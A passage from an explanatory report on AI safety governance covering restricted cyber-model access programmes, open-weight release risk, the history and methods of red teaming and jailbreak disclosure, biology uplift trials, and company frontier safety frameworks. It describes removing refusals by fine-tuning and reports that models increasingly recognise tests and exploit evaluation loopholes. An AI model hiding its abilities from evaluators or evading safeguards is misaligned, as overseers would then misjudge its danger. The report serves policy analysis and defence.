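Those honest users needed a way round the blocks. Anthropic already ran a Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on its weaker Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. On 6 October, it merged this with Glasswing into a programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos models (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The conditions below come from Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*.

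| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Work unlocked | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
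| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; reviewed with the US government |

Individuals show government ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company that wants Red Team Access must supply evidence of its security work, such as recognised staff qualifications or a testing accreditation. It must also carry out background checks and replace its digital access keys at least every seven days, because a criminal who stole an approved account would gain its privileges. By default, Anthropic records members' activity to look for misuse. Approval covers work on the member's own systems, but a security firm needs further permission to serve clients. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage.

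Some organisations will not qualify even if their paperwork is good. In an earlier version of the page, from October, Anthropic wrote that it considers whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over its access. It also takes more care with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. It may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion".

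Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that selective access turns AI companies into gatekeepers for the security industry. Some participants in the 2017 Oxford workshop had feared this concentration of power more than any other danger. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be a better home for projects like Glasswing. In October, Anthropic was still deciding who got access, though it made decisions about the top tier jointly with the US government.

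Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. By then, more than 33,000 of the total had been rated high or critical in severity. The count comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic thinks the real number is at least five times higher. Yet Anthropic (2026) conceded on 8 October that the project had not reduced cyber risk enough. A flaw remains dangerous until somebody fixes it and users install the fix, and most of that work still requires human time.

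### OpenAI's wider programme

OpenAI initially presented its approach as the more open one. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview in April. At the time, OpenAI was extending trusted access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that no company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted objective criteria, such as identity checks, and more automated decisions. But OpenAI also limited its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

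In August OpenAI divided the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters that screen requests about cybersecurity, though the model's own training still makes it refuse some of them. Daybreak Red adds models trained to refuse less. OpenAI tested each level of access on advanced requests, such as bypassing a log-in or linking several flaws into one attack, and published the results in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, the same model with Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Daybreak Blue therefore helps with routine defence but leaves nearly all advanced work blocked. Many defenders had been complaining about refusals from all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted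 new model* (2026).

The two programmes have since become similar. Both companies reserve offensive work for approved organisations, and neither lets members simply resell their access. The main difference, which has reversed since April, is that Anthropic now offers individuals more access than OpenAI does. Independent researchers can get a Mythos model with some safeguards relaxed through Anthropic's lowest tier. At OpenAI, individuals can apply only for Daybreak Blue, and only organisations in Daybreak Red can get relaxed safeguards on Astra, the first model OpenAI rated critical for cyber capability.

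### Where control ends

None of these measures works on downloaded weights, which the developer can neither monitor nor recall. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting its weights, and anyone who has the weights can undo it by training the model further on examples of complying with such requests. This further training, called *fine-tuning*, costs a small fraction of what the original training did.

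Meta tried to vet users while still giving them the weights. In February 2023 it offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied and agreed to use it only for non-commercial research. Meta reported in its LLaMA paper that a version with 13 billion weights beat the original GPT-3 on most tests. About a week after the release, someone posted the files on the forum 4chan, and they spread from there, as James Vincent reported in *The Verge* (2023). Meta asked websites to take copies down but could not remove those people had already saved. The vetting failed because a single recipient could share the files with everyone. That July Meta released a successor, Llama 2, which almost anyone could download.

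A developer that plans to publish weights has to judge what the model could do after a hostile user has altered it. OpenAI tried to measure this before August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They trained it for biology on tasks related to creating a biological threat, with access to a web browser, and for cybersecurity on hacking puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

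The altered model still did worse overall than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High", the level at which its safety policy requires stronger safeguards. It might have let people do slightly more in biology than other open-weight models did, but the researchers judged that it did not substantially advance the state of the art. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original model.

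Open-weight models have since improved quickly. On 16 October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that they trailed the best closed models in cybersecurity by six to seven months. If that lag holds for a model as far ahead of its rivals as Mythos Preview was in April, an open-weight equivalent was due in October or November. Restricting access would then have gained defenders about as much time as OpenAI's policy on GPT-2 did, for a model that cost vastly more to build. Anthropic wrote in April that abilities like Mythos Preview's would soon spread, and OpenAI had predicted in February that open-weight models with strong cyber skills were coming. Both companies presented restricted access as a head start for defenders, so its value depends on how many flaws people repair in those months.

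### The marginal-risk argument

Withholding a model may achieve little if similar tools are already available. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), arguing that people should judge an open-weight model by its *marginal risk*, the harm it adds beyond what closed models, search engines and other existing tools already make possible. They proposed that analysts identify a specific threat and assess how serious it is without the model and how well existing defences cope, before looking for evidence that the model makes things worse. Showing that a model can explain something dangerous is little evidence of marginal risk if a library book contains the same explanation.

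The test does not always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from sexual images of people created without their consent, because open image models made these easy to produce and defences were poor. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. That was reasonable in 2024, but after Mythos Preview a developer would have to reassess that risk.

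The chief objection to the marginal test is that its baseline moves. If each new open-weight model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each developer can truthfully say that it added little risk, and its model then becomes one of the existing tools with which the next is compared. After ten releases the total increase may be large, though nobody approved it. OpenAI's focus on what was new about GPT-2 had the same weakness. Defenders can answer that one developer's restraint does not lower the total if others publish anyway. That is often true, but it is at least as strong a reason for a common limit as it is for release.

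A developer can avoid the moving baseline by measuring against a fixed level of danger. OpenAI did this in part when it compared gpt-oss with o3, since the "High" level does not rise when a competitor publishes something. Still, a model's abilities can grow after its release. OpenAI observed in April 2026 that people were getting steadily stronger cyber results from existing models by giving them better supporting software and more computing time. The developer of a hosted model can respond by tightening its safeguards. But OpenAI could not withdraw the gpt-oss weights, so its tests had to cover every method that anyone would later invent.

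## Red teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities

A developer that wants to restrict only its dangerous models first has to find out which ones are dangerous. One method is red teaming, which means deliberately attacking the model to find its weak points. Another is a *dangerous-capability evaluation*, which tests whether the model can do something that would make serious harm easier. A red team that gets one bad answer has proved that the model can give it, but working out whether the answer would help a criminal takes much longer, and even the largest trials have not fully answered that question.

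### From war games to chatbots

Red teams began in the military. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game in which blue pieces represented its own forces and red pieces the enemy, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency brought the method to computing in the 1980s, using independent teams that imitated attackers to find weaknesses in classified systems.

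A full red-team exercise in security may test a company's staff and buildings as well as its software. AI developers use the term more narrowly. Majumdar and colleagues criticize most AI red teams for only looking for flaws in a finished model, when they should also ask whether the product is a good idea and how people will use it. The criticism fits early red teaming of language models, in which people mainly typed hostile requests into a chatbot.

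### Anthropic's 2022 study

In 2018 Brundage and colleagues asked what skills a person needs to undermine an AI system, but Anthropic's first large red-teaming study used people with no particular skills. In that study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 people in the United States made 38,961 attempts to get the company's models to say something harmful. Most of the participants came from Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small online jobs for pay.

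Each worker held a short conversation with an AI assistant. At every turn the assistant offered two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. At the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers then trained a separate model on the workers' choices to score replies for harmlessness, and used the scores to make the assistant safer.

The researchers compared four kinds of assistant, each in three sizes from 2.7 billion to 52 billion weights. The first was a plain language model, and the second was the same model given sample conversations that showed it how to be helpful, honest and harmless. The third generated 16 replies and kept the two with the best harmlessness scores. The researchers trained the fourth further by rewarding it for harmless replies.

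The assistant with the further training became harder to attack as it grew, whereas size made little difference to the others. The one that filtered its own replies resisted attack best at every size, though often by being evasive. The sample conversations gave no significant protection, although the same technique had looked surprisingly effective in Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed questions. This discrepancy is a good reason to test with live opponents. According to Anthropic's summary for policymakers, the workers rated their attempts to get misinformation as successful more often than their attempts to get help with digital piracy.

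About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, so the results reflect the habits of a small group. The researchers also didn't know the workers' areas of expertise. Unlike recognising an insult, judging whether a model's advice on a weapon would work takes a specialist.

### Experts and hackers

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts try to misuse it, according to the GPT-4 technical report. Their fields included cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. OpenAI used their findings to train the model to refuse dangerous requests more often. The experts could show that GPT-4 would answer a particular question, but without a comparison group they could not measure how much the model added to existing risk.

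That August the hacker conference DEF CON, in Las Vegas, opened red teaming to the public. Participants tested models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* counted 2,244 people and 17,469 conversations, or about eight each. The event lasted two and a half days and covered 21 topics, from hacking to misinformation (OODA Loop published a summary of the findings). Mislove (2023), an official in the White House science office, called it the first public assessment of its kind. CyberScoop reported that it exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems.

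Eight conversations are enough to find a careless mistake but not to explore a hard technical subject. The next year, the organisers changed the format and asked people for flaws missing from the model's published description, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. This change made a single embarrassing reply worth much less.

### What became routine

Expert testing before release became routine at the leading developers, which publish the results in a *system card*, a document issued with each model. Mass public exercises did not become part of the release process. The field also did not agree on what a red team should do, so a customer learns very little from being told only that a model was red-teamed. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes questions that organisers should settle in advance, such as which weakness they are looking for and what would count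 as success.

Software took over much of the work that Anthropic had paid crowdworkers to do. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, 2022) used one model to write test questions for another. The method showed that a chatbot discussed some groups of people offensively and leaked phone numbers and private training data. Automated testing can cover far more questions than a crowd can, but someone still has to decide which answers count as harmful. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of developing a red-teaming method, probably with a lot of automation, that would outperform the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme combined (Anthropic, 2026).

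### Bug bounties and the reporting of jailbreaks

A *bug bounty* is a reward for outsiders who find and report a flaw. Software companies have long paid bounties for security holes, and OpenAI and Anthropic also pay for certain *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. They most want reports of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests.

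Barton-Cooper, a research manager, and Gleave, who heads the testing organisation FAR.AI, find AI companies' programmes for reporting jailbreaks too secretive. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (2026), they explain that anyone who wants to report a jailbreak related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons must first be accepted into a programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. The company then grades the report by criteria it doesn't publish. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to discuss even a repaired flaw without its consent. The finder may not be free to warn a competitor whose model is vulnerable to the same jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. Barton-Cooper emailed a jailbreak to SpaceXAI, then called xAI, in October 2025 and received only an automatic reply.

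A working jailbreak is useful to criminals until the developer blocks it, so companies have good reason to delay disclosure, but not to prevent it permanently. Anthropic has shown this in cybersecurity, where it opened an unpaid programme with no confidentiality agreement after the US government's intervention over Fable 5. Participants may tell other affected companies, and may publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar terms for other dangers, with the harmful answers and full prompts kept secret.

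They also propose an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them consistently, warn every affected company at once and publish statistics on repairs. They model it on the coordination centre that has handled software flaws this way since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports on AI systems to the same centre. The tool depends on developers choosing to respond. Gleave's organisation tests models for many of these companies, so he has direct experience of the problem and a professional interest in how it is solved.

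### Why biology became the main concern

In 2022, researchers at a small American drug company published an experiment with a model that proposed new molecules for medicines. The model normally penalized molecules it predicted would be toxic. The researchers reversed the scoring so that it favored those molecules instead, and it proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. MIT Technology Review's Japanese-language article *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) still used that figure to introduce the subject.

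Nobody made the molecules, and their toxicity was a prediction. A poisoner would still have needed ingredients, equipment and training. But the researchers had needed only a small change to make a medical tool propose toxic molecules, and biologists were starting to use similar models to design proteins. The experiment helped draw attention to what AI might do in biology, where a weapon could in principle spread by itself. A separate worry about language models was that a chatbot might coach an untrained person through the laboratory work.

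### The steps of a modern evaluation

An evaluation starts with a *threat model*, a description of who might do what and what is stopping them now. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), most of them at Amazon, describe an attacker who has taken about one college course in a relevant science, has little money and wants to cause at least 100 casualties. A different threat model leads to a different test. For example, some developers withhold biological AI tools to prevent misuse, and an attacker might ask a coding model to rebuild one from its published description.

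Evaluators can't let people attempt the real crime, so they choose a *proxy task*, a harmless one that takes similar skills. To assess the threat of rebuilt tools, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how well coding models could recreate published biological AI tools (*Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, 2026). A proxy can overstate the risk if it leaves out the hardest part of the crime, or understate it if it demands more precision than a criminal would need.

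The evaluators then try to get the best performance the model is capable of, which they call *elicitation*. When a model refuses to answer, they learn something about its safeguards but can't tell what it knows. They therefore often switch safeguards off, supply tools such as a web browser, or train the model further, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If they do this badly, they will underestimate the danger.

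To measure *uplift*, how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools, researchers need a comparison group. In the best trials, they randomly assign people to use either the model and the internet or the internet alone. Any large difference between the groups is then probably due to the model.

Finally, someone has to judge whether the difference matters. Companies often tie this judgement to a *capability threshold*, a stated level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Developers should write the rule down before they see the results, because those with a product to sell can otherwise find reasons to call almost any result acceptable.

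### The planning trials of 2024

OpenAI published one of the first controlled trials in January 2024. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. The biologists with GPT-4 had a research version that would answer dangerous questions. All participants answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts marked the answers out of 10. With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, which means chance could plausibly explain it.

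In RAND's trial, published the same month, 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary, the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time.

These trials were too small to show that chatbots were harmless, though people sometimes cited them as evidence of that. RAND also tested models from the summer of 2023. Both trials examined written plans, and a person who can write a convincing plan may still be unable to carry it out.

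### The wet-lab trial

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested laboratory work directly by bringing 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into a biology laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Earlier trials of hands-on work had involved ten people or fewer, or had been short.

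The participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody made anything dangerous. They told participants what to achieve but not how. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous answers, and 76 to have only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

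Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with the models cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

The models seemed to help with some parts. In growing cells, 68.8% of people with a model succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without one, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

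Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" with ambiguous results. It did not name the trial, but it very probably meant this one, because Anthropic staff helped design it and the funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs.

The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

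### How a small trial can mislead

A few successes are weak evidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 5 of 75 people succeed at a task with only the internet, while 9 of another 75 succeed with a model. The success rates are 6.7% and 12%, a difference of 5.3 percentage points. A journalist could fairly report that the model had nearly doubled the number of successes.

To find the uncertainty, multiply each group's success rate by its failure rate, divide by 75, add the two results and take the square root. This gives a standard error of about 4.7 points:

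√(0.067 × 0.933 ÷ 75 + 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 75) ≈ 0.047

The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, runs from about −3.9 to 14.6 percentage points. The model could therefore lower the number of people who succeed by about 4 in every 100 or raise it by about 15, so the trial doesn't establish whether the model is dangerous or safe. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one observed, the researchers would need about 460 people in each group.

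The most important error for policy is reading "no significant difference" as "no difference". Active Site's trial is still evidence against very large effects. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the people with models would finish the core tasks. In an account published by METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI, one of the trial's leaders reports that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk because of the trial.

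### Lack of skill or bad advice

One explanation for the result was that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, practical know-how that people learn by doing and cannot easily get from text. Consistent with this, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

A later analysis of the transcripts, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), found another cause. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA, which takes no manual skill, and then join them. By the original count, 56 of the people with models chose correctly, but only 12 of them completed the task, a success rate of 21% for the hands-on part. Laboratory notebooks showed that many had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate could have been as high as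 41%.

The models in the trial often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift. The 41% is an upper estimate, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), by scientists at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, goes further. It argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so a lack of experience gives little protection. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher. But almost nobody in either group completed all three core tasks, even though they had a stocked laboratory and did not have to buy materials.

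### Trials at a computer

Models help novices much more when the whole task takes place on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken.

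The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison with them is less impressive than it sounds. Ten people without a science background did all the written and multiple-choice tests, and a few participants found some of the questions online. But these flaws probably don't explain a fourfold difference. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of the models. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

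Amazon's trial was larger and had a stricter rule for what counted as material uplift. Gupta and colleagues collected attack plans from 527 non-experts across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. To count, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least a tenth of the grading scale. It also had to appear both when people used the model to write a plan from scratch and when they used it to revise an existing one.

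Only the radiological plans met all the conditions for crossing the line. Amazon retrained the model and updated its content filter, and further tests found that the model no longer crossed it. The rule's precision is an improvement on 2024, but its conditions are hard to meet, so a model that doesn't meet them may still give some help. In chemistry, for example, the model improved the non-scientific side of existing plans by nearly enough to count.

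All these trials studied people with little training. Experts have less to learn, but they are better at asking questions and spotting wrong answers. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports tests in which biologists with doctorates wrote much better plans with the model than with the internet alone, though none of the plans was fully workable. METR warns that trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define.

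### Saturated tests and models that recognise a test

Companies cannot run a laboratory trial for every model, so they rely on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions that software can mark in hours. For years a poor score was good evidence that a model posed little danger, but models then improved. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Such a test is *saturated*, meaning that leading models do too well on it for their scores to separate the worrying ones from the rest. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviews a newer benchmark on which every model tested beat the typical human expert at tasks such as designing pieces of DNA.

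When Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, it said that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the passes were not strong evidence that the risk was high either, because the wet-lab trial had shown that test scores may be a poor measure of how much a model helps in practice.

Developers keep writing harder tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, to predict the results of 21 experiments that seven academics had run but not published, so the model could not have memorised them. The sample is small, though, and being able to predict an experiment's result is very different from being able to make a weapon.

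A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model does worse in a test than it would for a customer, the developer may miss a dangerous ability. Trials with human participants are probably less vulnerable to this, because the model receives ordinary questions from people doing real work.

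### Too little time to test

Human trials are too slow for developers' release schedules. A developer typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it, according to METR. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run, and developers launched four new leading models while it was under way. By the time the results came out in February 2026, the models it had tested were no longer the best available.

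Money was less of an obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million, less than one well-known biology benchmark. METR's account proposes running large trials about every six months, separately from any launch, to check whether the quick tests still predict what people can do. Between trials, companies would keep using the quick tests, and they would tighten safeguards if a trial showed more risk than those tests had. They could not do this for an open-weight model they had already released.

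The same account recommends building safeguards before any test shows they are needed. The filters that companies now use against weapons requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop, and a company that waited for proof of danger would start that work only after the dangerous model was finished.

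## Company frameworks that tie safeguards to capabilities

A worrying test result is of little use unless the developer has decided how to respond to it. Since 2023 many leading developers have published policies, called *frontier safety frameworks*, that set out their response in advance. These frameworks rest on an if-then rule: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it continues training the model or releases it.

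People can agree on such a rule even if they disagree about how soon a dangerous model will arrive. But the company writes the rule and can change it, so a lot depends on the wording.

### The rule applied to one model

In this example, a hypothetical laboratory is training a large language model and worries about biological weapons. The steps below follow the procedure that Anthropic published in September 2023, but the figures are invented.

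The laboratory first picks a risk domain, in this case biological weapons, and works out how an attacker might use the model. It then sets a capability threshold, which the model reaches if it can significantly help someone with basic scientific training make and use a known biological agent. It also specifies the safeguards required at that threshold. Before training continues past that point, the weights must be secure enough that criminal groups are unlikely to steal them. Before release, the model and its filters must withstand experts' attempts to get weapons advice from it.

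The laboratory tests the model during training. It starts with quick multiple-choice questions and runs longer tests only if the model does well on those. It also makes sure that refusals don't make the model appear less knowledgeable than it is.

Tests take time, so the model could pass the threshold between tests. The laboratory therefore sets its tests to give a warning early, which leaves a safety margin. Anthropic measured this margin in *effective compute*, roughly the amount of computing the model would have needed if training methods had not improved. Suppose the warning comes at 100 units of effective compute and the danger begins at 600, a sixfold margin, and the laboratory tests the model each time effective compute quadruples. In the worst case, it tests at 99 units and gets no warning, then gets one at the next test, at 396 units, still well short of 600. If it tested only after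 every tenfold increase, the second test would come at 990 units, well past the start of the danger.

This calculation works only if the company knows at what level of capability a model becomes dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to give a sixfold margin, and that it could not predict the margin with confidence using its methods.

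After the warning, the laboratory continues training if the weights are already secure enough. Otherwise, it pauses training and examines the model more closely. It may conclude that the test was too cautious, and then it writes a better one, updates its policy and resumes training. If the model is close to the threshold, training stays paused until the security is ready. If the model has already passed the threshold, the laboratory locks down the weights, and its executives consider deleting them.

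The laboratory decides separately whether to release the model. Specialists spend dozens of hours trying to get dangerous help from it with its safeguards on, and the laboratory releases it only if the specialists fail. Finally, the laboratory revises the policy, for example by replacing tests that have become too easy and defining the next threshold.

### The three original frameworks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, was the first of these frameworks. Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Level 2 covered the models of the time, including Anthropic's Claude 2. A model reached Level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic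 used "catastrophe" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A model also counted as Level 3 if someone could bring it to that level for less than 1% of its original training cost. Anthropic expected that someone who stole a model could almost certainly remove its refusals within that budget, so refusals could not keep a model at Level 2. The company compared the process to "building the airplane while flying it". It left Level 4 undefined but promised to define it before training a Level 3 model.

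OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. OpenAI graded models as low, medium, high or critical in each of four domains, once without safeguards and once with them. For biological and similar weapons, a model graded medium could help experts create a known threat. A model graded high could help anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university course, do the same, or enable an expert to develop a new threat. A model graded critical could help anyone create a known threat. OpenAI also graded persuasion, on a scale from models as convincing as a low-quality article to models that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests.

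Google DeepMind (2024) published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, with seven "Critical Capability Levels". Two concerned biology: helping an amateur develop a known threat, and helping an expert develop a new one. The company described five levels of security for model weights and four levels of safeguards for released models, but did not yet specify which levels each capability required. It called the technical means of reaching the strictest safeguards "an open research problem".

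| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | Catastrophic misuse, especially weapons and cyberattacks; self-copying | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; autonomy | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; AI research |
| Levels | Safety levels, with 1 to 3 defined | Four grades in each domain | Seven critical levels in all |
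| When to test | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, or after a major breakthrough | Every sixfold rise in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning (a goal) |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | No release above medium; no further development above high | Pause, or "implement additional protocols" |

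Anthropic made the firmest promise to pause. It committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause, appointed an officer to report on the policy every quarter, and required its board to approve changes. It allowed one large exception for emergencies, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

OpenAI applied its limits to a model's risk grade with safeguards in place, so it could release a high-risk model if safeguards lowered the grade to medium. The chief executive or a delegate made the decision. An internal advisory group made recommendations but could not block a release. The board could overrule the chief executive.

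Google DeepMind left itself the most flexibility. Its "additional protocols" could include more precise tests, which would let it continue while monitoring the model more closely. That is sensible if the tests show the model is still below the threshold, but it is a much weaker promise than a pause. An early critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum was titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*.

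### Changes in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, after using it for a year. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) repeated the commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. A review had found several lapses, including a round of tests finished three days late and tests that left out basic techniques for getting the best answers from a model. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the time between tests from three months to six so that staff would not rush them.

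In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, and split its threshold for automated AI research into two. In May it stopped requiring Level 3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. Anthropic had set no firm threshold for cyberattacks, but listed them as a capability to investigate, partly because the same skills help defenders. Less than a year after the May change, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version in February 2026.

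OpenAI made larger changes in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only the high and critical levels, because low and medium had played no part in its decisions. OpenAI would now track a capability only if the harm was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met these criteria. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research, because much of the necessary knowledge is classified and the materials are hard to get. It removed persuasion altogether.

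The revision also took two conflicting approaches to the moving baseline, the problem that each new model looks harmless compared with the last. OpenAI's high threshold for biology uses a fixed baseline, comparing a model with the tools available in 2021. But OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. Anthropic had rejected this reasoning in 2023, writing that other companies' dangerous models would not justify its own.

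Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the competitor clause. OpenAI argued that its own safeguards can do less good once a rival has made the same ability available. Before relaxing them, it would confirm that the danger was real, announce the change, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also remain more protective than the rival. These conditions would keep OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but standards could still slip if several companies each relaxed their safeguards a little in response to the others.

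Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) mostly added to the company's framework. It recommended a security level for each critical capability. Before general release of a model with a dangerous capability, staff now had to write a *safety case*, an argument that the risks were acceptably low, and get a corporate body to approve it. The first version had concentrated on misuse, but the update also addressed the risk that a model might deliberately undermine human control.

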